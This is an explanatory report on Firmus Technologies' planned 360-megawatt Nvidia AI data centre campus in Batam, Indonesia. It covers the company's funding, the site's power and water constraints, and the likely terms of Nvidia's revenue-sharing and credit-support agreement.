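# Firmus's planned 360-megawatt Nvidia data centre in Batam, Indonesia

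## Firmus, its partners and the business of renting AI chips

In June 2026 Firmus Technologies, an Australian company that rents out the computing power of AI chips, announced a 360-megawatt data centre campus on Batam, an Indonesian island just off Singapore. It plans to install up to 170,000 Nvidia chips there under an agreement that runs to 2034, and Firmus (2026) expected customers to pay US$25 billion to US$30 billion in the first six years. The campus is not yet running, and The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* reported a planned start in the first quarter of 2027. On 9 October 2026 Firmus withdrew a US$5 billion share sale meant to pay for many of its servers in Tasmania and Southeast Asia, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026).

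Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies the project's chips and owns shares in Firmus. It has more than US$170 billion at risk on companies like Firmus, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*, citing the news site The Information. DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre company, is developing the Batam site, where the first data hall had reached a construction milestone by early October 2026, according to Baxtel's *Firmus*, an entry in a data centre directory. DayOne's first data centre in Singapore is a 20-megawatt building, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center*, so the Batam campus would have eighteen times that capacity.

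### What a neocloud sells

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. It does thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas a conventional processor handles a few streams of instructions quickly. Nvidia's accelerators were developed from chips that drew computer game graphics, and people still call them graphics processing units, or GPUs. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and answering questions from millions of users occupies thousands more around the clock. Customers therefore want large numbers of them wired together in one place.

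The industry measures data centres in megawatts because electricity supply usually limits a site before floor space does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates that 18,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about 41 megawatts. That is 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, or about as much power as an electric kettle uses while boiling. One megawatt supports about 450 chips of that generation.

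Those 41 megawatts are IT power, the electricity that the computers can draw. Site power is larger because it also covers cooling, lighting and losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy a site consumes divided by the energy that reaches the computers. The Age's *From Jail to the C-suite* (2026), a profile of Firmus, puts the world average at about 1.5 and the best-known technology giants at about 1.2. On a grid connection of 100 megawatts, a PUE of 1.5 leaves 67 megawatts for chips, and a PUE of 1.1 leaves 91. Better cooling lets an operator rent out more chips from the same connection, which is why cooling was Firmus's selling point from the start.

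A neocloud is a company that mainly buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. According to *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026), Firmus sells reserved blocks of computing on multi-year contracts rather than machines by the hour. The customer gets dedicated chips for its own models. Firmus owns the chips, so it bears the risk that they lose their value sooner than expected.

Hyperscalers are the technology companies that buy the most computing, such as Meta, Microsoft and Google. They build their own data centres and can pay for them with profits from advertising, software or retail, while a neocloud has no such business to fund it. The two are rivals in principle, but hyperscalers are also among the neoclouds' best customers, because they want more computing than they can build in time. According to The Next Web, even Google was renting GPUs from SpaceX.

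Neoclouds often rent their buildings from a landlord. In Melbourne, Firmus's landlord is CDC Data Centres, whose chief executive, Greg Boorer, told The Age that CDC provides the building, power systems and basic infrastructure, and Firmus installs its own cooling as "the last mile". NVIDIA (2026) calls what the landlord provides "land, power and shell" capacity, and stresses that it can house several generations of equipment. The landlord collects rent on a long-lived asset, while the neocloud has a few years to earn back the price of its chips, which have a shorter life. Jason Boyes, chief executive of CDC's shareholder Infratil, called neoclouds "an emerging customer segment".

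The neocloud's main difficulty is timing. Firmus signs customers and orders chips against their contracts, but, as Sean points out, it has to find the cash for the chips before the customers start paying. Two contract terms make this possible. An offtake agreement commits a customer in advance to buy a project's output. The term comes from mines and power stations, whose builders also spend for years before they sell anything. A take-or-pay clause makes the customer pay for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. If a company reserves 10,000 chips for five years and its product fails after two, it still owes rent for the remaining three.

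Nobody knows what demand for AI computing will be in 2031, but with a take-or-pay contract a lender can instead judge whether a customer such as Meta will be paying its bills. Borrowing is harder for a neocloud whose customer is a start-up with two years of funding, because a take-or-pay clause is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt. The clause also helps little if the neocloud is late, since customers do not normally pay for computers that are not yet in place. Dina (2026), in *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value*, counted two of Firmus's seven sites as running in September 2026. Firmus had contracted, committed to or announced the other five.

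### From Bitcoin to AI

Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019. According to The Age, none had a technical or engineering background. Rosenfield had run a lingerie company, and Levee had worked in middle management in the resources sector. Curtis, Rosenfield's cousin, is a former investment banker who was convicted of insider trading in 2016 and sentenced to a year in prison. Curtis and Rosenfield became joint chief executives. Curtis's conviction could affect the company's finances, because the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) can refuse to list a company whose proposed chief executive fails its test of "good fame and character".

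Their first market was Bitcoin mining, in which computers race to solve arithmetical puzzles and the winner receives new coins. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so nearly all the money saved on cooling becomes profit. Firmus used immersion cooling, in which whole servers sit in a fluid that does not conduct electricity but carries heat away far better than air. It then sold ordinary computing from servers cooled the same way. *Firmus Supercloud sets a new standard for sustainable cloud computing*, by Canonical, the software company that supplied the operating system, describes a public cloud service running from an immersion-cooled data centre in Tasmania.

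Sources disagree about where Firmus began. Sean says it started as a Bitcoin miner in Sydney, while The Next Web places its first mining in Tasmania. Firmus's own statements favour Tasmania but are not fully consistent. Its website dates its work in Launceston, in the north of the island, to 2019, and Curtis called it "a proudly Tasmania-founded company" in a March 2026 press release from Aurora Energy (2026), the state's electricity retailer. But on 11 May 2026 he told a committee of the Parliament of Tasmania (2026) that the company was founded in about 2019 and that "we first came down here in early 2020".

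The May remark deserves the most weight, since Curtis was speaking to a Tasmanian audience and had good reason to claim the earlier date. It suggests that the founders set up the company elsewhere and built their first data centre in Tasmania soon afterwards. None of these statements mentions Sydney. Firmus later moved its headquarters to Singapore and then registered an office in Sydney before the float, as Capital Brief's *Data centre upstart Firmus secures Sydney office ahead of closely watched IPO* reported. Journalists have therefore had some justification for calling it Tasmanian, Singaporean or Sydney-based.

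Firmus turned to AI earlier than 2024, the year Information Age gives. In September 2022, *Launceston's role in launching computing juggernaut* (Treacy, 2022) already described it as a cloud computing firm with 25 employees in Tasmania, selling capacity for heavy work such as video analytics. In June 2023 the Singaporean data centre company ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) invested in a joint venture with Firmus to rent out GPUs for deep learning, the technique behind current AI models (STT GDC, *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres and Firmus Technologies forge partnership*, 2023). The Age puts that investment at US$100 million and credits Ted Pretty, then Firmus's chair, with helping to steer the technology towards AI after the price of Bitcoin began to fall.

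The joint venture, Sustainable Metal Cloud, shows what Firmus could build at the time. Data Center Dynamics' *Australia's Firmus launches immersion-cooled bare metal AI cloud with STT GDC* describes servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, held in immersion tanks inside one-megawatt shipping containers that Firmus called Hypercubes. The containers were to go inside STT GDC's existing buildings, first in Singapore before the end of 2023 and then in India and Australia. Firmus now uses the name HyperCube for its modular, liquid-cooled design for whole data centres.

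Firmus's Singapore operation has remained small. Sean puts the company's running capacity in November 2026 at 46 megawatts, of which 42 are in Melbourne, which leaves about four for Singapore. The planned Batam campus would be nearly eight times as large as that total.

Whether Firmus can make money against better-funded competitors depends partly on how good its cooling is. Curtis told an investor breakfast in August 2025 that Firmus both builds and operates at about half its competitors' cost. The Age reasonably questioned this. Firmus had repeatedly advertised a PUE of 1.03, but its spokesperson told the newspaper that the figure was a single measurement from an immersion installation in Tasmania in 2021, and that no recognised body certifies such figures. The company claims 1.1 or below for its new sites. Amr Omar, who studies data centre energy at the University of New South Wales, considers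 that range to be at the edge of what is possible only at 1.03.

Even a PUE of 1.1 would explain little of the claimed advantage. Lowering PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 saves about 8 per cent of the electricity for the same computing, and lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 saves about 27 per cent. A halving of running costs would have to come mostly from something else. Boorer defended Firmus's energy and water claims as largely accurate, but added that much of the performance depends on the building that CDC provides. In Batam, Firmus will work with a different developer in a hotter climate.

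### The Melbourne contract

Melbourne is the only place where Firmus has taken a large project from announcement to operation. Firmus (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would extend Project Southgate, its programme of Australian data centres, from Tasmania to the mainland in partnership with CDC and Nvidia. The first mainland stage was a A$4.5 billion investment in Melbourne. Firmus had ordered 18,500 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell GB300 chips and expected them to be online by April 2026. It planned to offer them to businesses, universities, public bodies and start-ups across Australia through its own cloud service.

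On 2 March 2026, Firmus (2026) announced a long-term contract, worth several billion dollars, with a single "leading global technology company" for about 18,400 GB300 chips in Melbourne. That is nearly all of the order that Firmus had earlier described as a resource for Australian users in general. The change makes sense for a neocloud, because one hyperscaler on a long contract is easier to serve than hundreds of small customers and much easier to borrow against.

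Firmus did not name the customer. Sean says the Melbourne hall serves Meta, so Meta is probably the customer. Firmus called the contract the second large one under Project Southgate. The company said it was also building a new campus in Tasmania for about 36,800 chips of the same type, due in late 2026.

The chips came online later than planned. Epoch AI counted 53 cooling units on the Melbourne building in May 2026, up from 30 the previous October, and judged that construction was not quite complete. It estimates that the building was running by 9 August. If so, Firmus missed its April target by up to four months, in its home country and in a building that already stood when it set the date. That is not an extreme delay for a project of this kind, but it is the best available guide to how literally to take the early 2027 target for Batam, where the building is also new.

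### Shares and loans, September 2025 to April 2026

Firmus paid for its expansion with equity and debt. Between September 2025 and April 2026 it announced three equity rounds, in which it sold new shares, and one large loan. Firmus must repay the loan with interest. It keeps the money from the shares, but the new shareholders own part of the company. The valuations are "post-money", meaning that they include the cash raised in the round.

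| Date | Kind | Amount | Source of the money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Equity | A$330 million | Ellerston Capital (lead), Nvidia and others | A$1.85 billion |
| November 2025 | Equity | A$500 million (about US$325 million) | Nvidia and Ellerston, among others | About A$6 billion |
| February 2026 | Debt | Up to US$10 billion | Funds led by Blackstone, with Coatue's support | None |
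| April 2026 | Equity | US$505 million | Coatue (lead), Nvidia | US$5.5 billion |

Firmus (2025) named Ellerston, an Australian fund manager, as the cornerstone investor of the September round. Startup Daily reported that existing shareholders Regal Funds Management, Archibald Capital and Tectonic Investment Management had also put in more money. Firmus' *Capital Raise to Expand Project Southgate Nationally* (2025) gives the amount and valuation of the November round but does not name the investors. *Nvidia-backed Australian AI company Firmus raises $325 million*, by Murdoch and Biju for Reuters, attributes their names to a person familiar with the matter. Coatue, which led the April round, is an American technology investor.

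The valuation more than tripled between September and November 2025. Firmus announced the mainland expansion of Project Southgate in those two months, but the Melbourne hall was still unfinished, so investors were paying for plans. The higher price let the founders raise more money while giving up less of the company. If all the money went into new shares, the September investors received about 18 per cent of the company for A$330 million, and the November investors about 8 per cent for A$500 million. By April the price had risen by roughly another third in Australian dollars.

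Nvidia took part in all three rounds. Boorer told The Age that companies like Nvidia and Blackstone do not bet on something "without a bit of substance behind it", but the newspaper noted that Nvidia has taken stakes in dozens of AI infrastructure companies, which then buy its hardware. That weakens Boorer's inference a good deal, because a shareholder that recovers part of its investment through sales of its own product can be less selective than one that depends on the shares alone. Ellerston and Coatue had no chips to sell, so their investments are better evidence of what outsiders thought Firmus was worth.

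When Firmus (2026) announced the April round, which was still subject to closing conditions, it put the equity raised over the previous six months at US$1.35 billion. The three rounds in the table total about US$1.04 billion at the November 2025 exchange rate, and the September round closed more than six months before the announcement. At least US$300 million must therefore have come from share sales outside these three announcements.

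The US$10 billion from February is a limit on how much Firmus can borrow, so it should be counted separately from the funding rounds. Gliddon (2026), in *Firmus raises $2.8b for AI factory expansion*, an article on a later share sale in August, includes it among the earlier rounds as A$14.2 billion. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Firmus on the loan, explains that Firmus can draw the money in stages, against signed long-term contracts with "leading hyperscalers and other blue‑chip AI customers". The loan is senior and secured, so if Firmus fails to repay, these lenders have a claim on the assets that back it and rank ahead of other creditors. It was for equipment in Melbourne first and then at other Australian sites. The hyperscaler contract that Firmus announced in March, less than three weeks after Milbank's notice, is the kind of contract that would allow it to draw on such a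 loan.

The Next Web described Batam as a campus that many AI-native companies, young companies whose product is built on AI, will share, whereas the Australian sites concentrate on hyperscalers. Firmus acknowledged in its June announcement that AI-native companies often need computing sooner than the capital markets will support their contracts for it. A start-up's promise to pay for five years is hardly a blue-chip contract in the sense of the February loan, and Indonesia is not among the places that Milbank listed. Firmus needed a backer for Batam with much stronger credit than its customers, so it turned to its chip supplier, Nvidia.

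## Why Batam: the site, the power contract and the limits on building in Singapore

### Singapore's limits and its neighbours' growth

Singapore is the main landing point for undersea cables in Southeast Asia, but it is short of land and electricity. It halted new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and The Straits Times' *Can't cook or shower* (2026) dates the construction boom in Indonesia and Malaysia from that pause. Singapore has rationed new capacity since then. In 2023 it chose four operators for new data centres, including DayOne, according to DayOne's *About us* page. DayOne's project there has only 20 megawatts, so Firmus was unlikely to get permission for 360 megawatts.

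Batam lies about 20 kilometres south of Singapore, and undersea cables connect the two. Light in an optical fibre covers 100 kilometres in about half a millisecond, so even a roundabout cable route would delay an AI model's answer by too little for a user to notice. A company can keep its staff, contracts and network connections in Singapore and put the machines in Batam.

Johor, the Malaysian state on Singapore's northern border, has gained the most from this arrangement. James Chai of Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute told AFP, in the same Straits Times article, that Johor's data centre capacity grew from 10 megawatts to 2.1 gigawatts in about five years. But Malaysia has become more careful. Its government said in July 2026 that it would approve data centres only after confirming there was enough energy and water for them. Johor residents have also protested over dust and flash floods.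 Batam has had fewer data centres to cause such problems, and it offers a tax advantage.

The whole island is a free-trade zone, where Indonesia charges neither import duty nor value-added tax (VAT) on goods from abroad. The VAT exemption matters more for servers, since computers face little or no import duty under a World Trade Organization agreement that Indonesia has joined. A company importing US$1 billion of servers into Jakarta would owe about US$110 million in VAT at the effective rate of 11 per cent that applied to most goods in 2025. It could normally recover that money later, so the exemption mostly helps cash flow. That still matters to a neocloud such as Firmus, which needs its cash early.

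### DayOne and its first Batam campus

DayOne began as GDS International, the overseas arm of the Chinese data centre operator GDS. Share sales to outside investors, including SoftBank's Vision Fund, reduced GDS to a minority shareholder, and the company took its present name in January 2025. It has kept raising money since, including the US$4.5 billion reported in Converge Digest's *Singapore’s DayOne accelerates growth with US$4.5 billion raise*. Its largest customer in July 2025 was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan (Correct)* (2025). These Chinese connections matter mainly because of American export rules.

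The company bought its first land in Batam in 2021, at Nongsa Digital Park, a special economic zone for data centres and other technology businesses. It developed the site in a joint venture with the Indonesia Investment Authority (INA), the country's sovereign wealth fund. In June 2025 two Singaporean banks, DBS and UOB, lent the project 6.7 trillion rupiah, which TechNode Global converts to US$413 million. UOB (2025) called this the largest rupiah loan ever made for a data centre. The loan was for three buildings, due by the end of 2025, with a combined IT load of about 72 megawatts.

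DayOne finished the three buildings late, by at most three and a half months. Epoch AI judged the third operational on 17 April 2026, partly because a company video posted that day showed the cooling fans turning on all three, but it may have been operational earlier. Bloomberg's sources expected the American software company Oracle to be the only tenant.

Nongsa is a fifth of the size of the planned Firmus campus, so DayOne's Johor campus is a better guide to what the company can build in Batam. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates, from satellite and drone images among other evidence, that the Johor campus already supports 473 megawatts of IT power. DayOne has therefore built at the necessary scale before, although in another country and on a different grid.

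### The Kabil contract

Nongsa had little room for another large project. Indonesia's chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said in July 2025 that the Batam digital zone had sold out, according to W.Media's *Batam zone ‘full’; govt plans expansion* (2025). DayOne chose an industrial estate at Kabil for its second campus. The Indonesian operator NeutraDC is also building at Kabil because the infrastructure there "was more ready than Nongsa's", a company representative said in Katadata's *A Digital Boom in a Thirsty City*.

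On 17 April 2026 DayOne signed a power purchase agreement for Kabil with PLN Batam, the local subsidiary of Indonesia's state electricity company. The contract is for 511 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or about 450 megawatts, which PLN Batam is to supply in phases over 2026 and 2027. DayOne described it as the largest long-term power purchase agreement in Indonesia. BP Batam (2026), the government agency that runs the free-trade zone, called it, more narrowly, the largest for a data centre customer.

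Megavolt-amperes measure the total flow that cables and transformers must be able to carry, and megawatts measure the part of it that does useful work. The ratio of megawatts to megavolt-amperes here is 0.88. If Firmus's 360 megawatts are IT power, the contract would cover a campus with a PUE of up to 1.25. If they are the power for the whole site, about 90 megawatts would remain for other tenants.

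PLN Batam later gave a figure that looks twice as large. In July, Alfian (2026) reported in *PLN Batam Siapkan Tambahan Listrik 2.070 MW* that DayOne had asked for "2 x 511" MVA and a company called EGS for 2 x 305 MVA. The "2 x" probably refers to two parallel connections, each able to carry the full load if the other fails. DayOne and EGS would together need about 1,440 megawatts if they used both connections at once, but in October Widodo (2026), in *Tinjau Ulang Rencana Ekspor Listrik ke Singapura*, put PLN Batam's commitments to all data centres at nearly 1,000 megawatts.

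Neither Firmus nor DayOne has said in its main announcement that the Firmus campus will be at Kabil. Firmus named Batam and DayOne in June but no site, and DayOne announced the Kabil contract in April without mentioning Firmus. The trade publication BTW Media places the Firmus campus at Kabil and links it to the 450-megawatt contract, but it gives no source for the location.

Circumstantial evidence supports BTW Media's account. Kabil is the only DayOne site in Batam known to have a power contract of the right size, and DayOne's Nongsa buildings are much too small and already have a tenant. The dates also fit, since the power is due in 2026 and 2027 and Firmus plans to open in the first quarter of 2027. The campus is very likely at Kabil, but confirming this would take a statement from Firmus or DayOne.

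On 29 September, Fary Djemy Francis, BP Batam's deputy for investment, said he hoped DayOne's Kabil site would be operating even earlier, before the end of 2026, according to Widodo (2026) in *Empat Data Center Kejar Operasi*. He may have meant only a first hall.

### A large load for Indonesia and for Batam

Indonesia had 580 megawatts of data centre capacity in July 2026 and a target of 1.3 gigawatts, according to the senior economic minister's figures in *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity* (Lempp, 2026). The Firmus campus would provide half of the 720-megawatt increase. The minister thought the whole expansion could cost up to US$720 million, or US$1 million per megawatt. That estimate is far too low, because the 2025 loan for Nongsa came to nearly US$6 million per megawatt and covered only part of that project's cost.

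Other forecasts differ so much that the national target is not a firm plan. The state utility PLN projects 3.5 gigawatts by 2030 and is preparing for 25 gigawatts of demand by 2034, according to Republika's *PLN Perkuat Infrastruktur Hadapi Lonjakan Kebutuhan Listrik Data Center 25 GW* (2026). Ahmadi reported in September, in *Data Center Butuh Listrik Super Jumbo* (2026), that BP Batam had counted 1.47 gigawatts of IT power in Batam's data centres. That is more than the minister's target for the whole country, but it includes sites that are only planned.

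The effect on Batam would be much greater than on Indonesia as a whole. A constant load of 360 megawatts uses about 3.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Batam shares a grid with the neighbouring island of Bintan, and their combined load was about 780 megawatts in October 2026. Even if the load stayed at that level day and night, the two islands would use 6.8 TWh a year. The campus would therefore add at least 46 per cent to their electricity consumption, and probably more, because ordinary demand falls at night.

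PLN Batam says it is ready to supply electricity to data centres. Its president director, Kwin Fo, told reporters on 18 October that there was no shortage and that reserves stood at 20 per cent, according to Ahmadi (2026), in *PLN Batam Klaim Siap Pasok Listrik untuk Invasi Data Center*. The reserve was about 150 megawatts, which is 19 per cent of the load or 16 per cent of the available supply. That is a third of the power promised to DayOne under its contract. The following figures come from several PLN Batam announcements.

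| Period | Available supply | Load |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 880.5 MW | 756.5 MW (peak, in May) |
| October 2026 | About 930 MW | About 780 MW |
| End of 2027 (target) | 1,200–1,300 MW | Not given |
| 2035 (projection) | About 3,691 MW | 2,540 MW (peak) |

If PLN Batam meets its 2027 target and demand stays the same, the islands will have 420 to 520 megawatts to spare. But Kwin Fo also said that demand was growing by more than 15 per cent a year. Another year of growth at that rate, even without a large new data centre, would cut the spare capacity to 300 to 400 megawatts. That might be barely enough for Firmus, but not for DayOne's full 450 megawatts, and it would leave no reserve if a power station broke down.

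Kwin Fo estimates that Batam's new data centres will at first use no more than 10 per cent of their total capacity (Widodo, 2026, *PLN Batam Bantah Blackout Dipicu Tes Data Center*). For DayOne's contract that would be about 45 megawatts, which the grid could already supply. Electricity should therefore not prevent an opening in early 2027, but a full campus in 2028 depends on power stations that PLN Batam has yet to bring into service.

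The same article reports that PLN Batam expects load to grow by 300 to 400 megawatts over the whole period from 2027 to 2032. This is hard to believe, because PLN Batam has promised more than that to DayOne alone, and the forecast conflicts with its own projection that peak load will triple by 2035. BP Batam expects data centres to account for more than half of the island's peak load as early as 2029. The figure of 300 to 400 megawatts may be an annual one that the newspaper misreported.

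### Gas now, solar later

Batam's power stations burn mainly natural gas, with some coal, and most of the firm new supply will also come from gas. Antara's *Batam tambah pasokan listrik 300 MW dukung investasi* (2026) describes 300 megawatts of new combined-cycle plant, in which exhaust heat from a gas turbine makes steam to drive a second turbine. Dalle Energy Batam signed the agreement with PLN Batam, according to RRI's *Batam Secures 300 MW Power Boost to Support Industrial Growth*. Running the Firmus campus entirely on plants of this kind would emit roughly 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

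In July, PLN Batam was preparing 2,070 megawatts of additional supply, and by late November it was planning 3,600 megawatts of extra generation by 2034, according to Tahang (2026), in *Dukung Investasi, PLN Batam Perkuat Keandalan Listrik dan Keamanan Siber*. Fary described BP Batam's policy as "Utility First, Investment Follows", and said that electricity must not lag behind investment. PLN Batam and BP Batam did roughly the opposite when they signed DayOne's contract before the supply existed. This is common in the power industry, because a utility needs committed customers before it can finance a plant, but it puts both sides at risk if the plant is late.

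Solar power will contribute less than the announcements suggest. BP Batam and PLN Batam signed a memorandum on more than 200 megawatts of solar panels on the same day as the DayOne contract. Panels near the equator produce about a sixth of their rated output on average, so 200 megawatts would supply around 0.3 TWh a year, less than a tenth of what the Firmus campus would use. PLN Batam now wants to add 100 to 200 megawatts every year and is considering the Tembesi and Duriangkang reservoirs as sites. *PLN Mau Perluas PLTS 100–200 MW per Tahun* (Tahang, 2026) reports that the reservoir plan has raised questions about how open the environmental studies are. Kwin Fo has promised to prioritise green energy but has not said how much of it data centres would receive.

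In an article of 29 October, Widodo called for a review of Indonesia's plans to export power to Singapore, arguing that commitments to data centres already exceed the two islands' capacity, which the article put at 844 megawatts. Under the export plans, Singapore would rely on Batam for electricity as well as for the computing that it has no room for at home.

A blackout hit Batam and Bintan on 12 October 2026, damaging public confidence in the grid. A rumour spread that tests at a data centre had caused it, at a time when many residents already blamed data centres for their water shortages. Kwin Fo said that no such test had taken place. He is not a neutral witness, but no evidence for the rumour has emerged.

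### Water

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it has to release outdoors. The liquid that cools the chips in Firmus's HyperCube design can circulate in a closed loop for years, so the site's water consumption depends on the equipment outside. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water. Dry coolers work like a car radiator and use almost no water, but they need more electricity, especially in a hot climate. *Indonesia’s data center boom raises alarm over water use* (Tasyarani, 2026) reports on research that found data centres in places like Batam rely heavily on mechanical cooling all year.

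Firmus did not say in its June announcement how much water the Batam campus would use. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a campus that released 360 megawatts by evaporation alone would need about 13 million litres a day. A campus with dry coolers would need hardly any. NeutraDC's site at Kabil is to use 3 million litres a day, according to Katadata, which calls the estate's infrastructure fragile.

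Batam depends on six reservoirs for water, and rain did not fill them in 2026. Many households in the Nongsa district lost their piped water during a long drought made worse by El Niño. Sulastri, a resident, told AFP that the crisis had lasted a year and had worsened in the last six months. The government sent tanker trucks, but she described their water as smelly and yellowish. On 5 October, after two months of protests, dozens of people blocked the entrance to Nongsa Digital Park, according to The Straits Times' *Batam residents protest against data centre expansion as water shortages worsen* (2026).

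Amsakar Achmad, who is both mayor of Batam and head of BP Batam, said data centres were not to blame and pointed to the weather. The water company, Air Batam Hilir, blamed the drought and an electrical fault. Amsakar has an interest in defending data centres, since BP Batam's job is to attract investors, but the official account is plausible. An industry source told AFP that the technology park takes its water from the Duriangkang reservoir, not from the Nongsa reservoir that ran low. Only two data centres on the island were operating at the end of September.

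The protesters have a stronger case about the future. Fadli (2026), in *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies*, counted at least 16 new data centres at various stages. If those sites used evaporative cooling and drew on the reservoirs, they would compete with households for water in the next drought. Hotmauli Sidabalok, a researcher at the water foundation Yayasan Amerta Air Indonesia, has warned of "environmental injustice" for this reason. The environmentalist Gari Dafit Semet does not oppose development but wants the government to balance it with sustainability. Global Voices' *AI-ready data centers are booming in Indonesia but water woes loom* (2026) reported both views in April, months before the blockade.

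The authorities have partly accepted the argument. In late September they told developers to build plants that desalinate seawater for cooling. Modern plants typically use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so desalinating 13 million litres a day would take only about 2 megawatts, or roughly half a per cent of the Firmus campus's load. The schedule is a bigger problem, because the order came only a few months before the planned opening and a desalination plant needs permits, a seawater intake and a way to dispose of the brine. DayOne can avoid most of that work if it uses dry coolers at Kabil, but its electricity bill would be higher.

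## June 2026: the agreement with Nvidia and who pays whom

The agreement between Firmus and Nvidia became public at the end of June 2026, when The Next Web (28 June) and The Business Times' *Australia's AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (29 June) reported it. Under the partnership, which runs through 2034, Nvidia supplies the chips, backs Firmus with its own creditworthiness and takes a share of the revenue. Firmus published few of the terms, and of the two largest numbers in its announcement, one is a maximum and the other is a forecast.

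### The ceiling and the forecast

The agreement covers "up to" 170,000 accelerators. Firmus's announcement gives no minimum, so it does not show how many Firmus must buy or how many Nvidia must deliver. In a post introducing the same business model, Nvidia wrote only that it expected the campus to grow to that size. The post is weak confirmation because it shares whole sentences with Firmus's announcement.

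Firmus wrote that, "based on customer commitments", it "expects to receive" US$25 billion to US$30 billion "from committed offtake agreements" in the partnership's first six years. The US$5 billion range suggests that customers had not signed contracts for the whole sum, since Firmus could otherwise have stated the contracts' total. Firmus named no customers in the announcement. Nvidia ended its post by inviting companies that wanted computing power to contact Firmus, so at least some of the capacity was probably still for sale.

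The figure is best read as a forecast of receipts rather than profit, based partly on signed commitments of unknown size. Firmus has to pay for chips, a building, electricity and interest out of that money, and it did not say whether the figure is before or after Nvidia's share.

### The path of the money

Firmus first has to buy the chips. Firmus and Nvidia both wrote that Nvidia earns "standard product revenue" as well as a share of the rent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that in its agreements with AI clouds, Nvidia earns revenue "on the upfront infrastructure sale", according to the industry analyst Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. The Next Web described Nvidia's programme as sharing revenue "rather than requiring upfront purchase", which is probably wrong.

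NVIDIA's report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 stated that customers generally pay shortly after delivery. NVIDIA sometimes allows 90 days to a year, but only to buyers with investment-grade credit, which means rating agencies consider their risk of default low. A young neocloud like Firmus would not normally qualify, so it has to raise most of the price of each batch from shareholders and lenders in advance.

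DayOne provides the building and, if the campus is at Kabil, holds the power contract with PLN Batam. Firmus presumably pays DayOne rent and passes on the cost of electricity, as neoclouds usually do, although neither company has published a lease. Firmus's customers pay Firmus for computing, and Firmus pays Nvidia part of that revenue.

Nvidia's share applies to "the supported capacity", which suggests that Firmus would keep all the rent from any chips it financed without Nvidia's help. The trade publication The Tech Capital reported that customers get computing power without having to back large infrastructure commitments themselves.

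### Why lenders hesitate over young customers

Lenders to a neocloud look mainly at its customer's credit, so a strong customer makes borrowing much cheaper. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of CoreWeave, a large American neocloud. CoreWeave paid 5.9 per cent interest on part of a loan supported by Meta's commitment, while its ordinary five-year bonds, without that support, yielded about 10 per cent. Meta itself could borrow at about 5 per cent, so lenders charged only about 0.9 percentage points for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver.

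Borrowing US$1 billion at 10 per cent instead of 5.9 per cent adds US$41 million a year in interest. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a similar rise in interest cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 per cent to 5.4 per cent. They expect smaller neoclouds with a shorter record than CoreWeave to pay more than 10 per cent, if they can borrow at all.

Young customers are a poor fit for these loans even when they have plenty of cash. Lenders are used to five-year take-or-pay contracts. But inference providers, which run AI models for others, refuse to sign for longer than a year, according to Nishball and colleagues. These providers would rather go without the computing than risk a longer commitment. A neocloud that relies on one-year contracts must rent out the same chips four more times before a five-year loan ends, at prices unknown when the loan begins. So even solvent customers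 may leave when rents have fallen.

Some neoclouds have solved the problem by asking short-term customers to pay up to the full price of the contract in advance. Start-ups can afford this only if they have just raised a lot of money, and it leaves them less to spend on their products. Nvidia wants to sell chips to more of these companies, so it has a reason to find another way.

### What Nvidia has probably promised

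Credit support is help from a financially strong company that lets a weaker one borrow. Nvidia could, for example, guarantee Firmus's loans, guarantee its rent to DayOne, or promise to rent the chips itself if nobody else does. Firmus and Nvidia have not disclosed which form the support takes, its limit, Nvidia's share of revenue, or who bears the loss if a customer defaults.

A promise by Nvidia to rent the chips is by far the most likely form of the agreement. In its July quarterly report, Nvidia described "AI cloud agreements" under which neoclouds buy its hardware and Nvidia commits to buy computing from them. A neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to someone else at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity or Nvidia uses it for its own research. If certain criteria are met, Nvidia also receives part of what the other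 customers pay. The intended users are start-ups, model builders and enterprises, much the same groups that Firmus named for Batam. Hudson Labs' summary of the filing lists the risk that Nvidia will have to buy any committed capacity the neoclouds fail to sell.

Nishball and colleagues describe how such an agreement typically works. For six years Nvidia stands ready to rent the chips at prices fixed in advance, which set a floor for the neocloud's revenue. If customers pay more than the floor, the neocloud gives Nvidia part of the difference. In their example for a GB300 chip, customers pay US$6.75 an hour in the first year and the floor is US$3.68. If Nvidia's share of the US$3.07 difference is 40 per cent, it receives US$1.23 and the neocloud keeps US$5.52. Over six years Nvidia takes about 18 per cent of the rent.

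These figures are illustrative, and each neocloud negotiates its own. But six-year floors would fit Firmus's timing well, since floors on chips installed in 2027 and 2028 would expire in 2033 and 2034, and the partnership ends in 2034.

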